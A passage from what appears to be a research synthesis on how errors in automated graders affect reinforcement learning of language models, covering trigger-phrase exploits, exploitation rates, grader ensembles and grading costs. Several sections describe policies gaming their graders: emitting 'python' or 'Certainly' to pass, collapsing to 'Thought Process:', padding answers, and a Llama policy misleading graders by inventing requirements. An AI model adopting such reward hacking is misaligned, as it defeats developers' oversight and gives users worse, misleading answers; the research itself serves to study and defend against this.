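| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models had started at 20.6% and 16.2%, so the "python" error made them lose almost all of their ability at this task. They stopped doing the arithmetic and instead wrote code that looked like Python, followed by an invented output. With the "Certainly" error, they put the word before a mostly sound calculation. Soon nearly every rollout passed, so all the grades in a group were the same and learning stopped. The formula predicts this plateau once J has fallen to zero.

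The grader's initial error rate did not reliably predict how much its errors harmed training. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that passed near misses on both sides of the correct value with one that passed them on only one side. The one-sided grader passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but the results were worse, probably because its reward taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

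False negatives that depend on a feature of the answer did much less harm, because a policy can learn to avoid the feature. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer written in English. Its false-negative rate began near 100%, so J began near zero, but this only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

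### When an exploitable error spreads

Even when the policy can reproduce the behavior that triggers a grading error, that behavior may never come to dominate its outputs. Egashira and colleagues found that this depends largely on how often the policy already produces the behavior and on the behavior's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that rollouts containing it would get from a perfect grader. A negative value means that the behavior tends to occur with wrong answers.

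They trained 51 more policies, each with a grader that passed anything containing a particular three-word phrase. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial rollouts and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. That policy learned to repeat its instructions without answering, and its accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of the initial rollouts. Its policy stopped using the phrase and reached 89% accuracy. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% and had a conditional advantage of +0.27, and its policy's accuracy plateaued at 68%.

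A trigger also has to earn more reward than honest work. When "python" earned a pass only 80% of the time, the Qwen policy began to collapse and then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither policy exploited it. This is probably because honest arithmetic can earn a pass more than 85% of the time once the policy has learned it, so an unreliable trigger stops being worthwhile. Grades from a trusted checker can also limit the damage if they are frequent enough.

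A policy can learn to exploit a grading error only if it sometimes produces the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" while solving these problems, so the error did it no harm. By contrast, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a policy that began training with 39% of its answers wrong but accepted. J was about 0.44, so the formula predicts improvement. But after 20 short rounds of GRPO, the share of answers that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%, while the share the grader accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%. The same happened in all five runs.

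*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) adds that the effect of a grading error depends on how many prompts share it. A wrong answer that the grader accepts on one prompt is reinforced there but discouraged on every prompt where the grader rejects it, so training suppresses it overall. If the grader accepts it on many prompts, it becomes more common. A wrong entry in an answer key usually affects only its own prompt, but a model grader's bias toward confident language could be exploited on almost any prompt.

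Researchers planted most of these errors, and errors in real graders may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines Python test suites that let some wrong programs pass. Gupta and Joshi report that these gaps raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi also describe a model grader that could be fooled by phrases that typically introduce reasoning. With that grader, 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as just the words "Thought Process:".

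### Why accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough

Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion is that the structure of grading errors matters more than their rate, which resolves most of the apparent contradictions in the research. Plesner and colleagues found imperfect grading good enough when they reversed grades at random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, but its incorrect answer keys came from the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that training on such keys lowered scores by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

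The evidence for this conclusion is strong but narrow. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few used policies with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several important results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and grader. Egashira and colleagues, however, found the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse with a non-Qwen model, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. Grading errors could affect much larger policies either more or less. Those policies can produce more kinds of trigger, but they also succeed honestly more often, so they have less to gain from tricks.

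Developers usually choose a grader by measuring its accuracy on a fixed set of answers with trusted labels. This can rule out a grader whose J is near or below zero, but a high J does not show that a grader is safe to train against, because the same error rate can come from scattered mistakes or from a single weakness that the policy can learn to trigger. A grader with J = 0.6 and purely random errors may be a better choice than one with J = 0.95 whose few errors all reward the same phrase. More training can make up for the first grader's random errors, but with the second grader it gives the policy more time to find the phrase.

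A fixed test can also miss a weakness entirely. If one bad rollout in 1,000 contains a trigger, a test set of 1,000 bad rollouts has a 37% chance of containing none. One pass over DeepSeekMath's questions produces about 9.2 million rollouts. If half of them are bad, the policy will produce the trigger about 4,600 times at that rate. The policy may still stop producing it, as happened with "let me verify".

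The policy's answers also change during training, so error rates measured beforehand can become outdated. Gupta and Joshi cite a model grader that, working without reference answers, correctly rejected 68% of bad answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Neither model was being trained against that grader, so the drop occurred without either one learning to exploit it.

Developers can look for weaknesses in a grader before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) shows that simple automated searches can find exploitable bugs in grading programs, such as a checker that accepts the first number in an answer. Such a search finds only the tricks it tries, and a policy may try others. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

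## Experiments that change only the grader

To measure how much a stronger grader helps, a developer can train the same policy twice on the same prompts, changing only the grader, and compare the results by a third standard. Several research groups did this in 2026, and the stronger grader made a large difference in some experiments and none in others.

### A weak and a strong grader with the same rubrics

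Mahmoud and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, GPT-4o-mini graded one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model, graded the other, with all other settings the same. Each run went through its prompts five times with 16 rollouts per prompt, so each medical grader graded about a million rollouts.

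The grader read the whole rubric at once and returned a short explanation and a yes or no for every criterion. The reference grader was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, given the same instructions. On answers the policy wrote before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical judgments and 75.8% of science judgments. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

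The published error figures are shares of all judgments, so calculating J from them requires knowing how many criteria the answers met. The panel gave the untrained policy about a quarter of the available medical reward. If the policy also met a quarter of the criteria, J would be about 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.81 for GPT-OSS-120B. If it met half of them, J would be about 0.66 and 0.84. In both cases, J is well above zero for both graders, and random errors at these rates would only have slowed learning.

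### New credit that the panel rejects

GPT-4o-mini's errors slowed learning and also made its marks diverge from the panel's. Its marks for the medical policy kept rising throughout training, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

Some of the rise in the training score was real improvement. To separate it from false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what the policy had just learned. Every 25 steps it answered the same 300 test prompts, and they counted a criterion as newly credited if the training grader credited it now but had not done so 25 steps earlier. They then calculated

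exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts only if every panel model rejects it.

| Field | Training grader | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
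| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise because the policy gains more false credit or because it makes less real progress. The panel's flat scores suggest that slower progress was at least part of the cause. With larger policies, the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, the rate under GPT-4o-mini again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, although the panel scored these policies higher overall.

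Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort all 53,447 false credits from the four runs. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the grader inferred something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. GPT-OSS-120B gave about a seventh as many false credits as GPT-4o-mini, but in nearly the same proportions. It seems to have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree, so a longer run or a policy that explores more might still exploit them.

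HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, provided a check from outside the experiment.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 50 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The two graders were equally good for the first 50 steps and almost equally good for the first 200. After that, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini lost about a fifth of its gain, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving until about step 350. A developer who stopped the GPT-4o-mini run at its peak would have gotten about three quarters of the best improvement that GPT-OSS-120B produced.

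Each setting had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck. The panel also does not clearly agree with human experts more than GPT-OSS-120B does. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with about 3,200 expert labels in each field, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on met and unmet criteria. The panel models scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Some of GPT-OSS-120B's high agreement with the panel may therefore come from tendencies these models share.

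### Knowing when to stop

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. Their *self-internalization gap* compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric. The policy writes ten answers to each test prompt while the rubric is in its instructions. The researchers then compute how probable the same policy finds those answers once they take the rubric away:

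gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write, without the rubric, the answers it would have written with it. Those rubric-guided answers make a good target, because even the untrained model earned 0.75 of the available medical reward when it could see the rubric, compared with 0.25 when it couldn't.

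In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training grader's score kept rising until the end or very near it, so it gave no indication that the policies trained with GPT-4o-mini had stopped improving. For the three sizes of medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, while stopping at the training score's peak lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. Both losses are small because the panel's score stayed almost level after its peak, so by this measure the extra training was mostly wasted effort. Measuring the gap also assumes that the rubric is correct, so a developer can't use it to detect a bad rubric.

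### Stronger models that were not better graders

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five graders on the medical prompts and rubrics published by Gunjal and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini then scored the resulting policies on the 3,931 English conversations in HealthBench.

| Training grader | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% |
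| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% |

The policies trained with the best and worst graders scored 4.3 points apart, slightly more than the worst grader's policy gained over the untrained model. But the ranking didn't follow the graders' general capability. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader came first here, and their strong one came third. The policy trained with GPT-4o scored 33.5%, no better than the one trained with the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

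The test favored the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, because GPT-4o-mini also graded the final evaluation. When GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different developer, regraded the same answers, that policy's score fell to 30.8%, and the score of the policy trained with GPT-4o fell to 28.5%. The score of the policy trained with DeepSeek barely changed, at 33.2%, and was now the highest among the regraded single-grader policies. The regrading did not include the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B.

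The researchers also trained science policies and tested them on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions that can be marked without a model. The scores initially ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%. When the researchers tested one policy per grader with the answer choices in ten different orders, the range narrowed to between 36.1% and 38.4%, with overlapping margins of error. The untrained model scored 37.0%, so this test gives little reason to prefer any of the graders.

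In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found no benefit from a larger grader. They trained a 32-billion-parameter policy three times with identical data and settings, changing only the grader. Before training, the policy scored 68.6% on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model compares pairs of answers. It scored 71.2% after training with Qwen3-235B as the grader, 71.9% with the much smaller Qwen3-32B, and 70.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results on legal questions were similar, with Qwen3-32B again slightly ahead.

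Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their rubrics, which contain most of the knowledge that the grader needs. One of their criteria is whether the answer explains that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding. A small model can check that, but if the criterion were only that the explanation be accurate, the grader would have to know the science. In terms of the informed-oversight argument, they gave the grader more information so that it would need less skill.

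Their graders also made opposite mistakes. On 100 judgments that people reviewed, Qwen3-235B wrongly gave credit 16 times and wrongly refused it once, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly gave credit once and wrongly refused it 18 times. The reviewers could see the models' verdicts while deciding, which may have influenced them, but a difference this large is probably real. The policies still came out about equally good.

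Zhang and colleagues trained for only 60 steps, though, or about one pass through the data. Mahmoud and colleagues' two medical policies still had the same HealthBench score at step 50. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that a small grader can improve a policy early in training, but the run may have been too short for the policy to learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose a grader for *Eat Your Precision* by testing five candidates on 40 medical answers before training. They compared each candidate's judgments with the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the highest average correlation with that verdict over five kinds of judgment, at 0.714. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B reached 0.696 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.672.

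Forty answers are too few to separate scores this close, and Ryu and colleagues did not train policies with the losing candidates. The scores for each type of judgment are more informative than the averages, because a single ranking hides differences between graders. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B was the best at deciding whether an answer met a criterion (0.735, compared with 0.719 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) but much worse at recognizing factual errors (0.542 compared with 0.703).

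### Why GPT-OSS-120B did well in one study and badly in another

GPT-OSS-120B's worst result as a grader came from a length limit, not from answers worse than the untrained model's. Liu, Harrington and colleagues ran some of their tests on 1,000 HealthBench prompts with answers capped at 1,024 tokens. In those tests, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 20.8%, the lowest of the four single-grader policies they list and below the untrained model's 26.6%. About 97% of its answers reached the limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the same policy scored 32.2% on the full HealthBench set.

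In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answers grew to 2.8 times their original length with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader and to 4.1 times with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-OSS-120B's tendency to reward long answers therefore depends on how the developer uses the model as well as on the model itself.

The two groups used GPT-OSS-120B differently. Mahmoud and colleagues had the grader explain each verdict before giving it, and a program added up the weights. Liu, Harrington and colleagues asked for one overall mark with no explanation, gave the grader the criteria without their weights, and ran the reasoning models with little or no reasoning. Because GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, it may lose much of its advantage when it gives only a number.

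It is less clear that the single overall mark was to blame. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* that separate verdicts give a more robust reward than one holistic score, and their grader judges each criterion in its own request. But Gunjal and colleagues got better policies from an overall mark than from adding up criterion scores with fixed weights. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded each medical criterion in isolation, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

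The amount of training may matter most. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained for 100 steps and graded 6,400 rollouts per run, compared with about a million in each of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs. GPT-4o-mini was also a good grader early in those longer runs, so its first place in *Judging the Judges* is compatible with its later failure in them.

Neither group varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. A developer's choice of grader still involves more than the model, because the instructions, the reasoning budget and the form of the verdict can change the grader's behavior enough to reverse a ranking.

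### Graders that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, directly tested how reasoning in the grader affects training. They used GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort as a "gold standard", treating its score from 0 to 9 as an answer's true quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores on about 164,000 examples. Some of these graders gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out reasoning modeled on GPT-OSS-120B's. They then trained three small policies against the graders for up to 1,200 steps, using as many machines to run the reasoning graders as to train the policies.

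The graders that scored immediately ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them eventually failed. Most policies reached the maximum score from their own grader while their gold-standard scores fell. With a larger grader, the gold-standard score generally peaked higher and fell later. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point did not prevent the fall, and neither did giving the 14-billion-parameter grader rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B had written.

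The policies trained with reasoning graders of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving by the gold standard. Results on a fixed test would not have predicted this, because the 14-billion-parameter grader without reasoning agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly better there than the 4-billion-parameter grader with reasoning did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

But much of the gain did not reflect better answers. Gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of the most successful policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned a strategy, used throughout, of misleading the grader about what the task required and how well the answer met those requirements. GPT-OSS-120B still gave high scores when its instructions were rewritten to guard against this strategy.

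The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 judged the policy's answers better than Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which ranked this 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. The policies built on two Qwen models scored lower on that benchmark, so not every training run produces a trick this effective.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also varied how the graders learned to reason. Some learned through reinforcement learning alone, without copying GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. They agreed with the gold standard about as well (85.1 and 86.0) as the 4-billion-parameter grader that had copied that reasoning, but the policies trained with them fell in gold-standard score just as policies did with graders that didn't reason. In another test, they trained 8-billion-parameter graders to reason at different lengths, averaging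 43, 200 and 982 tokens. On average, longer reasoning led to policies with higher gold-standard scores.

These results are hard to interpret because a high gold-standard score can come from a good answer or a successful deception. A grader that copies GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, so a trick that works on the small grader may also work on the large one. The experiment shows that the grader's reasoning changes what a policy has to do to get a high score, but it is weaker evidence that this reasoning leads to better answers.

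Liu, Yu and colleagues' results also give a reason to be cautious about GPT-OSS-120B's good record in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Its exploitation rate stayed flat there, but those runs lasted only about 475 steps and may have ended too early to show a sudden rise. Liu, Yu and colleagues' policies made their sudden gains only after 700 steps. The two situations differ, however, because none of those policies trained directly against GPT-OSS-120B, and it gave them one overall score without using a rubric.

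### Combining several graders

Using several graders may cover one model's blind spots, and the simplest way to combine them is to average their marks. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, the policy scored 30.7% on HealthBench. Policies trained with only one of the two graders scored 29.6% and 33.8%, so adding the weaker grader gave a worse result than using the stronger one alone.

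Averaging the graders' marks helps most when their errors are unrelated, but the errors here were largely one-sided. In four other runs, GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model graded the same 25,600 rollouts and disagreed strongly about a quarter of them. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher mark in 99.6% of those cases. In one case, GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 out of 5 to an answer that directly contradicted an essential criterion, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. The average, about 3.5, is still high for a bad answer. Subtracting the group's mean would remove leniency that applies equally to every rollout, but not leniency toward particular answers.

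Liu, Harrington and colleagues had more success with a rule that ignores disputed rollouts. If two graders' marks differ by more than a chosen share of the scale, the trainer replaces that rollout's score with the mean of the undisputed ones in its group. The disputed rollout then has zero advantage, so the policy learns nothing from it. With Gemini and DeepSeek, the rule removed about 5% of rollouts and raised the score from 30.7% to 34.7%.

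They combined the rule with a measure of each grader's confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible mark before it writes one, and the trainer can use the average of the marks under those probabilities instead of the single mark. It then weights each grader by

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the grader's marks)

A grader that is certain of a score of 4 has a confidence of 1, while one evenly split between 3 and 5 has a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as the graders, confidence weighting alone gave 33.0%, slightly less than either grader on its own. Adding the rule for disputed rollouts raised this to 36.4%, the best result in the study. GLM-5.3-Flash also ranked this policy first, at 35.5%.

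The improvement is less certain than these figures suggest, because small changes in the cutoff had large effects. In one series of tests with Gemini and DeepSeek, ignoring rollouts whose marks differed by more than 30% of the scale gave a score of 33.0%, but a cutoff of 35% gave 27.3%. The first cutoff removed about 5% of rollouts and the second about 2%. Ordinary variation between training runs seems a likelier explanation for the gap in scores than such a small difference in rollouts. If so, it could also account for much of the 4.3-point spread between the five single graders, since the medical comparison has no repeated runs.

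Even when ignoring disputes works, it can discard one grader's correct objection to a dangerous answer that the other accepted, as Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't help when both graders make the same mistake. A policy that can deceive both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 would pass a panel of those two without any dispute.

### What remains when the grader is strong

Even a flawless grader rewards only what the rubric specifies. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader against answers from the same model before training. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

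On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. A longer answer has more chances to include a listed fact and loses little if it also includes a false claim. The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose as they did.

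The stronger grader reduced the loss in quality, but on its own it never brought a policy level with the model it started from. In medicine, overall quality judged without the rubric fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The judges were told to score conciseness and count false claims, so a reader who values thoroughness might rate the trained policies higher.

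Ryu and colleagues kept the same grader and changed the reward. The usual rubric reward measures only coverage of the criteria. They added precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and combined the two:

reward = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

High coverage can't make up for very low precision. To judge necessity, the grader matches sentences to criteria and splits one point of credit per criterion among the sentences that address it. If three sentences address the same criterion, each gets a third of a point, so repetition earns no extra credit.

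| Reward | Coverage on test prompts | Answers preferred to the untrained model's | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

GPT-5.4 made these comparisons without the rubric, and the result held under different judging instructions. Ryu and colleagues also tried a simpler repair, which only added two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring that every part be necessary and the other that every claim be correct. This failed, with the policy winning only 4.3% of comparisons.

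This change to the reward makes the grader's knowledge more important. A small model can often detect whether an answer mentions a listed fact, but to measure precision it must also identify false statements that the rubric doesn't list. In Ryu and colleagues' selection test, the grader they chose had a correlation of 0.703 with the frontier models' verdicts on factual correctness, compared with 0.350 for GPT-OSS-20B.

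## What strong grading costs and how to pay less

A grader that can spot false statements usually costs more than one that only looks for listed facts, and the developer pays the difference on every rollout:

grading cost = rollouts × grader calls per rollout × tokens per call × price per token

Model providers charge less for each token a model reads (input) than for each token it writes (output), so the two costs have to be calculated separately.

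### Two runs at list price

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists the model, one of the strongest on sale, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model with public weights, costs $0.15 and $0.60 outside peak hours, according to DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

Suppose the grader makes one call per rollout, reads 2,000 tokens (the prompt, the rubric and the answer) and writes 500 tokens of reasoning and verdicts. A grade then costs 3.6 cents with Fable and 0.06 cents with Flash, a ratio of 60 to 1.

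The small run in the table below is the same size as one that *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used to test its grading software: 50 training steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt. The large run has 100 million rollouts, which the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) gives as the minimum for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from October 2026.

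| Run | Rollouts | Claude Fable 5.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12,800 | $461 | $7.68 |
| Large | 100 million | $3.6 million | $60,000 |

DeepSeek doubles its prices for 35 hours of each week, so a large run that graded around the clock would pay about $72,500.

Rollout length affects these costs the most. If each rollout is a 50,000-token record of an agent's work, grading with Fable costs 42 cents per rollout and $42 million for the large run. Grading the same run with Flash costs $780,000.

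Grading each criterion in a separate call also costs more, because the grader rereads the answer each time. Ten calls would raise the price of a Fable grade from 3.6 to 18 cents, even if the ten verdicts still came to 500 tokens in total. But Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text cached from an earlier call, which brings the total for ten calls down to about 4 cents.

Rao and Callison-Burch actually paid about $12. They called their grader, Gemini 3 Flash, separately for each criterion, which came to about 7.4 calls per rollout and 95,000 in all. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, improved from 0.756 to 0.795 on held-out prompts at its best checkpoint. When GPT-5.4-mini graded fresh answers from the starting model and that checkpoint, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. The training score began to fall after the third of five passes through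 the prompts, so spending more on the same run would not have helped.

### What a developer pays to run its own grader

List prices include the seller's margin. Instead of the list price, a developer that grades with its own model pays for the machines that run it, and those machines could otherwise be generating rollouts.

In their experiments on reasoning graders, Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run its grader. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 3,840 GPU-hours each for training and grading. These graders had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, about as many as the policies. A grader much larger than its policy could need more GPUs than the training does.

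This expense matters more now that reinforcement learning takes up so much of the budget. Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. For DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, reinforcement learning took 0.14 million processor-hours, about 5% as many as pretraining, so doubling that to run a grader would have added little to the total. Beam's reinforcement learning took about 7.1 million processor-hours, compared with fewer than 4.1 million for pretraining, so doubling it would add more processor-hours than pretraining used.

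Beam's figures of 7.1 million processor-hours and 100 million rollouts work out to 4.3 processor-minutes per rollout, which would cost roughly 28 cents at an assumed $4 per processor-hour. A 3.6-cent Fable grade would add 13% to that cost, but a 42-cent grade of a long agent record would more than double it.

A developer who rents a grader also has less control over it. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from September 14 it would answer requests for its older V4 Pro model with V4.1 Flash. A training run that was renting V4 Pro as its grader on that date would have changed graders partway through. Developers can avoid this by running a model with public weights themselves. However, DataNorth notes that DeepSeek has published neither hardware requirements nor speeds for V4.1 Flash, so the cost of running that model is hard to estimate.

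### What extra grading effort buys

A grader's reasoning before its verdict is often the largest part of the cost, and it has diminishing returns. The table shows how well Liu, Yu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter graders agreed with GPT-OSS-120B, scored out of 100, at three lengths of reasoning. The last column shows what the reasoning alone would cost at Fable's output price.

| Average reasoning tokens | Agreement | Cost for 100 million grades |
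|---|---|---|
| 43 | 79.9 | $0.17 million |
| 200 | 86.0 | $0.80 million |
| 982 | 89.3 | $3.9 million |

The first 157 extra tokens raised agreement by about 6 points, and the next 781 by about 3. The last 3 points may still justify the extra tokens, since policies trained with longer-reasoning graders generally scored higher by the gold standard.

Comparing answers in pairs takes more compute than scoring them one at a time. Eight rollouts need eight scores, but they form 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the grader sees each pair in both orders. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise grader took about six times as long on the same machines. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, describe a scheme that picks one rollout at random and compares all the others only with that one. For eight rollouts, this takes 14 comparisons in both orders, and the number grows in proportion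 to the group size instead of its square.

The sixfold expense did not prevent deception. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a Llama policy trained with the pairwise grader scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard's hard prompts. The policy trained with a smaller grader, which scored answers one at a time, got 39.1%. The first policy got its higher score partly by adding invented requirements to the user's request and then meeting them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real.

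Another way to spend more on grading is to call the same model several times. Rao and Callison-Burch took the majority verdict of three or five calls to Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic chatbot conversations. Accuracy rose by at most 1.1 percentage points from 60.4%. With GPT-5.4-nano, it fell by 2.0 to 4.1 points. Each setup was run only once, so these differences may be noise, but they give little support for paying three to five times as much.

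They also found that Gemini 3 Flash cost a sixth to a fifth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a grader and ranked three research systems in the same order. Matching rankings might be enough for a developer choosing a product, but reinforcement learning depends on individual verdicts, and the two graders disagreed on about a fifth of those.

### When a better grader pays for itself

A cheap grader can cost more overall if its errors force the developer to generate many more rollouts. The following illustrative calculation assumes that all grading errors are random.

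Random errors multiply the average learning signal by J, the measure of how informative the grades are. Averaging over N rollouts reduces the noise in proportion to 1/√N, so the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to J√N. To keep that ratio constant, N has to grow as 1/J², which gives

relative cost = (cost of a rollout + cost of grading it) ÷ J²

Suppose a cheap grader costs 1 and has J = 0.6, and a strong grader costs 10 and has J = 0.9.

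| Cost of a rollout | With the cheap grader | With the strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.6 | 24.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 13.6 |

The strong grader is more cost-effective when rollouts are expensive, because it wastes fewer of them. It breaks even with the cheaper grader when a rollout costs 6.2 times as much as a grade from the cheaper one.

At the earlier prices, grading a 28-cent rollout with Fable costs 3.6 cents, which makes the total about 13% higher than with Flash. By this formula, Fable would pay for itself if it raised J by 6%, for example from 0.80 to 0.85. If the grader has to read 50,000 tokens, the total is 2.4 times as high as with Flash, and J would have to rise by 56%.

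The calculation assumes that J stays constant during training, that the noise is about the same with both graders, and that the developer has enough time and prompts to make up for bad grades with more rollouts. The result also depends on how much the noise matters. Rad and colleagues' equations follow the average update and leave out sampling noise, so the number of steps grows only as 1/J. With this scaling, the costs in the first row become 18.3 and 22.2, the cheap grader costs less overall, and the break-even point moves from 6.2 to 17. A real run probably falls between the two calculations, depending on how noisy its updates are.

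The formula doesn't hold when the grader has exploitable errors, because extra rollouts give the policy more chances to find them. It can therefore justify paying for a strong grader, but a cheaper grader may be unsafe even when the formula favors it.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a strong grader

A developer can use a cheap grader for most answers and call a strong one only when the cheap grader is uncertain. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They estimate that a reward model needs about one generated token per verdict, while a reasoning judge often needs more than 1,000.

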